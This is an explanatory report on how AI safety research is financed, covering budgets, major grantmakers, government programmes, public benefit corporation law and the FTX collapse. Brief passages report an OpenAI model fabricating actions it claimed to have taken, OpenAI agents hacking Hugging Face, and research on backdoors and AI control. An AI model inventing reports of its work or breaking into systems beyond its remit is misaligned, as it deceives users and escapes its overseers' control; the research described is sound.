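# How AI safety and interpretability research is funded, and whether selling products can sustain it

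## What safety research costs and the kinds of organisation that do it

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (making a system pursue what its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out from a neural network's internal activity what it is computing and why) and evaluations (testing what a system can do and tends to do). Foundations, governments, investors and AI companies' customers all pay for some of it, and people who own shares in those companies increasingly do too. Any of them can stop paying, and each gets something different for the money. The question is which of these sources can sustain a research agenda for years, and how much relying on them would compromise it.

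### What the researchers do, and who benefits

In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes alignment research as the study of how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Some of the work is experimental and some is close to pure mathematics. Resolution, a new and unusually large charity, wants to prove that certain training procedures would settle on safe behaviour if they ran for long enough. It expects to prove this only under simplifying assumptions, not for real neural networks, and then to bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

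Interpretability researchers study the very large arrays of numbers that make up a neural network. They build tools that find patterns in the numbers, then check whether the patterns mean anything. Apollo Research, a London group, described two such checks at its launch in 2023. The first is whether a relationship the tool found correctly predicts what happens when someone changes those numbers, and the second is whether the tool can find a backdoor hidden in the network.

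Evaluators mostly work from the outside. METR, a charity, measures how much an AI agent can do on a computer by itself, and has more recently studied whether agents might take actions no human intended. Transluce, the charity that wrote *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, tested OpenAI's o3 model before release and found that it persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for the user.

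Researchers publish most of their safety work, and anyone can use a published method. A company that contributed nothing towards a test for deception can run it the day it comes out, and if the test prevents a disaster, people who have never heard of it benefit as much as those who funded it. Economists call this a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others, and excluding people who didn't pay is impractical. So every potential funder has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, and none is obliged to go first.

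One exception is that a developer may well pay for a private report on its own model. Apollo also said in 2023 that it might one day sell auditing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and interpretability tools. People who argue over selling products to fund alignment mostly disagree about how much work these exceptions cover.

### Salaries, computing and access

Salaries take most of the money at many of the smaller groups. Apart Research, which trains and supports new safety researchers, put the cost of twelve months at $954,800, according to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. Of that, 73% was pay for eight full-time staff, 16% went on programme costs such as research software and travel, and 11% on indirect costs and the fee of its fiscal sponsor. The pay works out at about $86,000 a person. MIRI (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,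 expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, of which roughly two thirds was for people. (MIRI used to do technical alignment research and now does mainly communications and policy work, so it needs fewer machines than most.)

These groups hire against AI companies. A fellow at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gets a stipend of $3,850 a week, which would come to about $200,000 over a full year, and this is a temporary research placement and not a staff job. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, wrote that fundraising to some degree limits whom METR, which she founded, can recruit, given what the companies now offer. Resolution has decided to pay well above the norm for charities and universities, and concedes that it won't match the value of a frontier company's shares. (A frontier company is one that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic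 or Google DeepMind.)

The same Anthropic fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing, nearly as much as the stipend of about $16,700.

Computing is taking a larger share of costs, mainly because AI systems now do part of the research and their owners charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, "which means lots of tokens", plus specialised chips for small and medium experiments. Kelly reports in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* that they spend this much each day. Over 250 working days that is $1.75 million for one researcher, more than Apart's whole budget. This is an extreme case, since OpenAI makes its own tokens and these are its heaviest users, but a charity working the same way would have to raise the money.

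Testing has also become more expensive as the tasks have become longer. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, allows each model $300 and 72 hours for every problem in one mathematics benchmark. The benchmark has 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), so testing a single model can cost $20,400, and each new model adds to the total. Transluce, which trains AI systems to read the enormous records that other AI systems produce, planned to expand its computing budget tenfold as part of an $11 million fundraising target. Donors have begun to fund computing separately. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $600,000 for a computing budget in July 2026, apart from the grants for general support. These examples cover only a handful of budgets, not the whole field, and a group that writes policy papers will spend much less on computing.

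Safety research also needs access to models, which often doesn't appear in a budget because the companies give it away. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, received ChatGPT Pro and Codex access from OpenAI, which its *Financial Transparency* values at $120,000. Barnes rightly counted free access among METR's conflicting incentives, because even a company that has never donated to an evaluator can make the evaluator's work much harder by switching off an account. Paying for access may not solve this. Resolution expects companies to hold back some of their best models for long periods and to share them, if at all, only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security.

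### Grants, shares, sales and runway

A grant is money given for a stated purpose that the recipient never repays. It usually lasts one to three years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field, and its *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The donor gets no ownership, but it can decide whether to keep funding the work when the term ends, and sometimes earlier. Of the $160 million in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is base funding and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

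An equity investment gives a company cash in exchange for a share of its ownership. Young companies sell shares in successive rounds, which investors call Series A, Series B and so on. Charities can't raise money this way because they have no shares to sell. Like a grant, an investment doesn't have to be repaid, and the two can feel much the same to a researcher. But investors expect their shares to become worth more than they paid, and they commonly get votes, and often board seats, that they can use to push the company toward that goal.

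Revenue is what customers pay for something the organisation delivers. A customer has no say over the organisation beyond deciding whether to buy again, but if enough customers want the same thing, their demand will determine what the staff work on. Epoch sells consulting and evaluations to AI companies, investors and governments. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it can publish, and puts the profit mainly into its public research. This is a cross-subsidy, in which profit from a product funds research that does not cover its own costs. When Transluce set its $11 million target, it earned about 20% of its funding and hoped to grow that into a sustainable business. MIRI's 2025 book was a *New York Times* bestseller, but producing and promoting it cost far more than any income it brought in.

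However the money arrives, what a manager watches is runway, the time an organisation can go on at its present spending before the money runs out:

runway in months = reserves ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

An organisation can keep running for as many months as its cash divided by its net monthly spending, which is its spending minus any income it can count on. A lab with $12 million in the bank that spends $1 million a month can run for a year. If it also earns a reliable $200,000 a month from customers, it can run for fifteen months, though losing a customer would shorten that.

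MIRI, for example, expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserves and spend $8 million in 2026, giving it a runway of fifteen months without further donations. If it spent $10 million a year, the top of its projected range, the reserves would last twelve months. It wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it set out to raise $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) records that donors gave about $1.8 million, over two thirds of it on or after 25 December, which unlocked another $1.6 million in matching funds. Together, these extended the runway to about twenty months at $8 million a year. MIRI then expected to spend much of 2026 fundraising, until large new gifts changed that plan. A short runway hampers research well before the money runs out, because the people who would run the research are writing to donors and because it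 is hard to offer anyone a three-year project with fifteen months of salary in the bank.

### Where the researchers work

Many independent groups are charities, or projects housed by one. A new group often starts with a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds the money and employs the staff for a project with no charity of its own. Apollo began this way under Rethink Priorities, with a $1.4 million gap in its first-year funding and a plan to leave after six to twelve months. Donors get published work and some influence over its direction, and they can stop funding it by declining to renew. A fiscal sponsor legally controls the account and can also end the arrangement. How exposed a charity is depends on funder concentration, the share of its money that comes from its largest source. At Resolution that share starts at 100%. METR lists many foundations, pooled funds and individuals,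 and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, which wanted to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. FAR.AI says it spreads its sources to keep its independence and get through changes in funding conditions.

Universities and government institutes have other sources of money. A professor's salary normally comes from the university, so if a donor drops a project, the junior researchers lose their jobs but the professor loses only the project. In return for its money, the funder gets papers and people trained in the subject. Ministers and legislators decide a government institute's budget, and in return they get advice and staff who can judge the companies' claims independently. The American think tank IFP wants Congress to give the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at least $84 million a year. The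 British institute, UK AISI, also awards grants, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, and can add cloud computing and API credits (prepaid use of a company's models). The grant money is partly private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total, and Anthropic is also a backer.

An independent company gets its money from investors, who receive shares, and from customers, who buy audits or software. It can fail if investors sit out the next funding round or if customers don't buy. Apollo was considering this route when it launched, but said it was "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives" and would ideally rely only on philanthropic or public money. It later changed its legal form.

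The last kind of organisation is a team inside a frontier company. Executives can move its people and computing to other work without asking any outside donor, and the company gets first use of the results and a large say in what becomes public. The researchers gain considerably from being there. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes work that depends on frontier models and significant computing as often difficult for independent researchers, and few of them would disagree. Resolution's founders considered joining a company and listed model access, security and sight of the training process as things they would have gained. They stayed out because they might find that alignment is very hard and want to say so loudly, and because they think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They were recruiting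 and fundraising when they wrote this, which is a reason to discount their account somewhat. Outsiders can still check the claim about too few approaches by looking at what the company teams publish.

### What a public benefit corporation is

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a status that people often cite as a protection for safety work. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a for-profit company that names one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. Its board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. At least every two years, it must send stockholders a statement assessing the company's performance against objectives and standards that the board chose. The company does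 not have to publish the statement unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

The duty leaves directors a lot of freedom. It sets no minimum spending on the public benefit and no ceiling on profit. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so those people cannot sue. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can enforce the balancing rule. In a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. For a company worth $100 billion, 2% would be $2 billion, so going public makes a suit far easier to bring. A director who is informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision.

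A court first applied these rules to directors in July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe a private PBC that needed capital and raised it from two existing investors through convertible debt, a loan that can turn into shares. Conversion would increase the investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal, and the court dismissed the claims. It held that directors selling control of a PBC cannot aim only for the best price for stockholders, as directors of an ordinary Delaware company must. It also read the "sound judgment" test as ruling out only outright waste.

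Those stockholders were complaining about money, so nobody yet knows how a court would treat a board that neglected its public purpose. The text of the statute would give such a board wide discretion. This corporate form protects directors about equally well whether they choose to spend on safety research that earns nothing or decide to spend less.

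## Grants from foundations, pooled funds and governments

Most independent safety groups depend on grants, and a small number of very rich people supply most of the money. These donors usually leave the choice of projects to professional staff, panels of part-time evaluators, or individuals who have a budget and can spend it within days. An applicant's wait and chances of a second grant depend a good deal on which of these decides.

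### How Coefficient Giving makes a grant

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook) and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz and Tuna still supply most of its money. Its staff usually find grantees through their own research and not through applications, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds the field. (Manifund is itself a small grant platform.)

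In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, describes where its grants come from. Some applicants answer a published request for proposals, and the grant investigator often reshapes what they ask for. Other grants are renewals, where staff look for the best-performing grantees and encourage them to expand. Sometimes there is no applicant, and staff who think the field lacks something, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, recruit a founder and help that person start an organisation. Coefficient has moved towards recruiting founders as its staff have come to expect powerful AI sooner, and it closed its request for proposals on AI governance to free staff for this work.

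At Coefficient Giving, once an investigator recommends a grant, usually only one other person has to approve it. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) presents this as one of several recent changes to cut delay. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first talking to him. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient confirmed Resolution's $160 million six weeks after their first conversation. Applications through the open request for training programmes, events and similar work may take up to three months.

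Since September 2026, would-be founders have also been able to approach Coefficient through Project Tailwind, which has no deadline. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to start developing an idea, $2 million to $20 million for a young organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million for one that is ready to grow.

Recent large grants run for two or three years. Renewal depends on the funder's staff time as well as the grantee's performance. Muehlhauser concedes that some groups his team would like to expand are waiting in a queue, and that the team can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months to see who could use more money. A waiting group with a year of money left has to decide whether to hire before it knows whether it will get more.

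Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and its S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds in which outside evaluators advise donors, and it has no comparable staff of grant investigators. For most of SFF's history, the only donor in these rounds was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

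An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund fills in one form, which first goes to a group of about 40 "speculators". Each can approve a small early grant from a budget that Manifund puts at roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. The early grant also gets an applicant into the main round, and the fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. Charities, projects with a fiscal sponsor and companies can apply, but an independent researcher without a sponsor can't be recommended for a grant.

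The full round takes six to eight months. The main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the S stands for "simulation". The evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, give each application a marginal utility function rather than a vote. This function is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how many dollars the group already has. The curves normally slope downwards, because a group's first $100,000 may pay for its only researcher, while its tenth $100,000 may pay for something it could do without.

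A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such curves turn into grants. Suppose a recommender values the next dollar to groups X and Y like this, where x and y are the dollars each already has:

next dollar to X = 10 − x/100,000

next dollar to Y = 6 − y/100,000

If this recommender has $600,000 to allocate, it gives the first $400,000 to X, because until then each dollar is worth more than 6 at X and at most 6 at Y. The next dollar would be worth 6 at either, so the recommender splits the remaining $200,000 evenly between them. X ends up with $500,000 and Y with $100,000, and another dollar would be worth 5 at either.

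Tallinn, the donor, similarly sets a curve for each recommender, which shows how much he values deferring to that person as the amount grows. The software then simulates many cases in which he delegates different sums to different people. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves during the round, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts by hand.

A group with a few strong supporters can get a large grant this way. In 2025 SFF had a main panel of six recommenders and two specialist panels of three, one on freedom and one on fairness. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, got $1,002,000 through the freedom panel and only $12,000 through the main panel. To help groups that many recommenders like moderately, SFF adds a "synthetic mean recommender", which averages everyone's curves with equal weight. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from this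 average.

The donor's curves can affect how much a panel directs more than the announced budgets do. SFF estimated that the freedom panel would direct $2 million to $4 million in 2026, but it directed $31.22 million, about half of the round's $63.13 million.

About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which pay out only as a group raises money elsewhere. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, all but $215,000 of it as a matching pledge. SFF uses these pledges to bring in other donors, and its algorithm favours applicants who accept them. A group with no other donors to approach may collect very little.

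SFF does not renew grants. Past recipients must apply again, often to different recommenders, and SFF warns them that earlier success does not guarantee another grant. A recommendation does not guarantee payment either. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommendation it had published three days earlier, because of the recipient's public statements. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the company that runs the process, had already acknowledged that the 2026 round caused confusion and delay, and that his company did not go ahead with some grants that evaluators had recommended.

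Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026, is trying to run a similar process with less work for everyone. Applications for its first round closed on 23 August. Recommendations were due about two months later, and by 1 November it had not published any results. It expects the round to distribute about $45 million, and it charges donors 5% on top of their grants. It aims to hold a round every month and make decisions in two to three weeks, which would make it much faster than SFF.

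### Fast small grants

BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, gives "rapid grants" of up to $20,000, which suit someone who needs $3,000 for computing and can't sensibly wait eight months for it. The form takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 of these grants, worth $3.5 million, or just under $3,000 each. It also pays people up to $200,000 to move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, with a decision in 12 days on average. It has made 95 of these larger grants, averaging about $59,000. New organisations can ask for $20,000 to $200,000 to cover their first six to twelve months, and should hear back in about four weeks.

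On Manifund, applicants post their proposals in public, and donors give budgets to "regrantors", who decide for themselves what to fund. An approved grant can be paid out within days. One fund on the platform, the Falcon Fund, mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within a week.

Small grants take longer elsewhere. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and aims to reply in six to eight weeks, although it warns on its form that the wait may be longer. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. It aims to give applicants an answer or invite them to talk within 21 days.

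Timaeus, an interpretability group, is probably the best example in favor of quick grant decisions. Four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to start it in August 2023, and *Regranting in 2026, now more than ever* (2026) reports that it later merged with Resolution. Manifund chose this example while raising money for more regranting, so it is weak evidence of how often such grants fail. Still, one success like Timaeus would justify many failed grants of the same size.

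A project started with a small grant may need a bigger funder within a year, so BlueDot offers to introduce its new organisations to Coefficient. BlueDot also gets much of its own money from Coefficient, including a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025. In September 2026 it took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers. BlueDot's staff make their own decisions, but a researcher who goes there to avoid depending on Coefficient still partly depends on it.

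### How much comes from one source

Manifund's table for November 2026 puts figures on most of the philanthropic money. The descriptions and totals below are additions to it.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
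| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evaluators advising Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators advising several donors | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
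| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation with fast grants | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers's fund | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | Public platform with regrantors | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M |
| **Total** | | **about $566M** | **about $1.85B** |

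Funder concentration for the whole table is Coefficient's row divided by the total:

2025: $409M ÷ $566M ≈ 72%

2026: $1,000M ÷ $1,852M ≈ 54%

Coefficient's share falls even though it more than doubles its giving, because the other funders' total rises from $157 million to $852 million. That rise is the least certain part of the table. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and the foundation has not yet published a list of the grants behind it. Without that row, Coefficient's share in 2026 is 62%. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down, and an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed $350 million for Longview.

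The 54% share in Coefficient's row is too high if Manifund is right that the $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. Coefficient's September post, however, gives the same figure for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, and counts more than $150 million of biosecurity grants separately. For 2025, $85 million of the $409 million came from a general fund for catastrophic risks. Replacing the $409 million with Coefficient's own figure of $351 million lowers the 2025 share only slightly, to 69%.

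The table also counts some money twice, for instance when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot uses the money to make grants. This makes the total too large and Coefficient's share too small. The table leaves out most government money and everything AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so these are shares of philanthropic funding, not of all funding for safety research.

There are also fewer independent donors than funds. Tallinn pays for $34.10 million of SFF's 2026 main round and Moskovitz for the other $29.03 million, or 46%. Moskovitz also offered about $5 million for the first round at Lightcone Commons. Good Ventures still provides most of the money Coefficient Giving gives away. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million out of more than $1 billion across all its causes.

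A charity could list Coefficient, SFF, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot as its funders and still get most of its budget from one couple. Having all four would give it some protection, because different people make the decisions and SFF's recommenders can fund a group that Coefficient's staff have turned down, but it would have much less protection if Moskovitz changed his mind about funding this work.

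### The largest recent grants

Most of Coefficient's grants of over $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million to Resolution, equal to more than a quarter of the total in Manifund's table for 2025. The money covers Resolution's salaries and computing, plus a small budget for other alignment researchers and for shared services that Resolution depends on. None of it is for training large models. Resolution plans to seek a mix of donors once it can show that partly automated alignment research works, so it will have only one funder during the years when it has the fewest results.

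Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years to expand its existing work. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient helped start Redwood and has continued to fund it. Redwood works on AI control, meaning precautions that should still hold if a model actively tries to get around them. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face.

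Coefficient renewed its funding of Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four. The grant pays for roughly tripling Epoch's capacity, with more benchmarks and data and new work on the economics of AI. Epoch lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the total, so this is probably the first year's instalment. SFF gave Epoch $451,000 in the same month. Coefficient gave about 98% of the money in the 2026 donations listed on Epoch's page, which leaves out donations below $70,000. Epoch also earns money from consulting, so Coefficient's share of its total income is somewhat lower.

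FAR.AI presents itself as the most diversified of the four, but most of the money committed to it in 2025 may have come from one funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes that year's commitments, which are for more researchers, a new technical governance team, fellowships for at least 20 people a year, and more workshops. It doesn't say how much came from each funder. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), which copies Coefficient's grant records, lists a single grant of $28.675 million in September 2025. Neither FAR.AI nor Coefficient confirms that figure in its announcements. If it is correct, Coefficient supplied as much as 95% of the total. SFF's $919,000 recommendation in the same year is consistent with that, since most of it was conditional on matching donations.

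Donors used to pay for a few salaries at a time. They can now fund an entire research organisation, including its computing, for several years. So far only Coefficient does this at scale, and the groups that have grown fastest on its money will have the most difficulty replacing its grants.

### Government programmes and pooled public money

Governments could in principle supply a large independent source of money. Their programmes are still small beside Coefficient's.

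The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. When it announced the first 60 awards, it added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. Resolution's grant alone is more than four times as large. UK AISI describes the programme as global, so applicants need not work in Britain. Its awards are £1 million at most, so they suit a single researcher or a small team better than a new institution.

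OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the programme's money. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and UK Research and Innovation, a government funding body. Because the grants come through a government institute, there is some distance between OpenAI and the researchers, and those who wouldn't take a grant from OpenAI directly may be happier to accept one. But if the companies withdrew, the programme would have noticeably less to give.

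In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, with help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It pays for university-led work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance (showing that a system meets its requirements). Only American universities can apply to its second cycle, which excludes charities such as Redwood and FAR.AI. Applicants had to submit abstracts by 6 November 2026. Awards are about $1.5 million over one year, which is a generous sum for a university laboratory but a short time for research.

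Foundations, companies and public agencies also fund particular subjects together. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA jointly offered up to $10 million for research on safety when many AI systems interact. Individual awards go up to $1 million over one or two years. Applicants to calls like this one can wait a long time for a decision. Schmidt Sciences closed two other calls in May, one on interpretability, and promised decisions in the summer, but by 1 November it hadn't announced recipients for either.

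### Whether money is still the limit

Coefficient Giving, which committed $352 million in a single month, argued in October 2025 that the field needs more donors. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety and security in 2024. Much of its argument, though, concerns grants that other donors are better placed to make. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, and some conservative policy groups may be a poor fit for it. A group working on European policy benefits from having recognisably European funders. Other donors can also back projects that Coefficient has missed.

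Many of Coefficient's best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures, so outside donations allow Good Ventures to give them more. If a group caps one funder at a share c of its budget, each outside dollar makes room for c ÷ (1 − c) dollars from that funder, which is one dollar with a cap of one half and 50 cents with a cap of a third. For all these reasons, Coefficient believes it can usually point other donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures funds. That estimate is Coefficient's own and comes from a post inviting donors to take its advice. The cap also matters only for grantees that keep to one, which Resolution and Epoch evidently don't.

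Muehlhauser's May 2026 article claims that dozens of philanthropists want to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that too few people can find and check places to spend it. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He writes that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money will usually sit in an account for another year. The article was a job advertisement, but Coefficient had just extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

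The writer Scott Alexander, who has been an SFF recommender, objected in the comments. He said he could immediately name five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He added that SFF takes on people like him for a month or two, and they allocate millions of dollars on fairly simple grounds. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

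Muehlhauser replied that a good group may still be short of money because Coefficient's staff haven't got to it yet, because the extra work is worthwhile but falls below Coefficient's standard, or because the group is trying to diversify its funding and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". He added that most of the new staff time would go into devising strategy and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than judging an application. His reply answers part of the objection, but it doesn't explain why Coefficient couldn't also use temporary evaluators, as SFF does, to clear its queue of existing grantees.

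Founders may be even scarcer. Coefficient says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders get no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, such as policy work in neglected countries or better security software for AI companies. More money alone would not produce those applications.

Some people with small, workable projects still can't get funding. In July 2026, the platform grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of its 581 applications, but the money covered only 33. A year earlier, recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had found more projects to support than Tallinn was paying for. SFF listed the extra projects in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), hoping other donors would fund them. Some of those gaps may have closed as budgets grew in 2026.

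Muehlhauser and Alexander disagree less than they seem to. Coefficient has more money than its staff can award, while a group that wants a second large funder struggles to find one. New donors would help such groups, but less so if they all take Coefficient's advice, as more than 20 individual donors did in 2025, because the financial risk would be spread but the same people would still choose the projects. Coefficient admits it was slow to see how much advances in AI had raised the value of technical safety research. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with its own donors and about one full-time staff member, was already paying for some of that work.

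## What happens to research when a donor stops paying

A research group can lose its funding because a donor loses their fortune or changes priorities, or because the organisation that passes the money on closes. It can also lose staff when a funding decision comes too late. Many of the groups that took money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 lost grants they had counted on, and some then received legal demands for money they had already spent.

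### The FTX Future Fund

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the main donor to the FTX Future Fund, which opened on 28 February 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set out a plan to give away at least $100 million that year and said the fund could in principle spend up to $1 billion. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of these, but only about $20 million. The fund gave another $34 million to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many safety researchers come from that movement, so grants outside the AI category probably funded some safety work too.

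The fund gave more than 100 outsiders grant budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and its staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours. These outsiders made 60 of the 76 AI grants. About two thirds of all their grants were for less than $50,000, so many of those who relied on the fund were probably individuals or tiny projects with little money in reserve.

A few organisations got much more. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the AI Alignment Forum and the discussion site LessWrong, received about $4 million. Fortune (2022) reported $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, which advises large donors. The fund's chief executive also advised Longview.

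The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, quotes their concern about possible "deception or dishonesty". They expected many committed grants to go unpaid. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* page puts the fund's lifetime grants at around $100 million, less than the staff had counted by June. Part of the difference may be money the fund promised but never sent.

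The collapse harmed researchers whether or not they had been paid. A Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) described some at top universities who never received the money they were promised, and others who were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

### Clawbacks

A clawback is a bankrupt estate's legal demand for the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy. Under American law, an estate can sometimes recover a gift even from a charity that did nothing wrong and spent the money as the donor asked. A 1998 act protects some charitable donations, but not gifts from corporations or gifts made to defraud creditors.

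FTX's estate had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. *FTX Examiner Report*, which Molly wrote for the legal team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reports a court-appointed examiner's finding that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing anyone. The estate's lawyers started with the largest donations and decided that the smallest weren't worth the legal fees. That can't have been obvious to people with small grants, because Molly knew of many with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters.

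Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, repaid all its FTX money. Oliver Habryka reported in *Habryka's Quick takes* that its American arm had asked the court to approve a $22.5 million settlement, equal to all the money it had received from FTX in 2022. Including the British arm, the total was about $26.8 million. Effective Ventures said it had already secured the money and that none of its projects would have to contribute. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX funds.

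Lightcone, which Habryka runs, had already spent almost all of its grants by the time FTX collapsed. It offered the estate about $700,000, which was most of what it had left and roughly 17.5 cents per dollar it had received. Habryka says the estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer and sued. The estate's claim also included a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid into escrow for a property purchase, though Habryka says Lightcone never owned that money. By early 2023 Lightcone had run out of money, and it stayed in debt until about the third quarter.

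Habryka asked Lightcone's two biggest funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for money to give back to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined. SFF gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing debts to others. Habryka also ignored some of the FTX estate's letters, as every bankruptcy lawyer he interviewed had advised, but he later thought ignoring them was a mistake.

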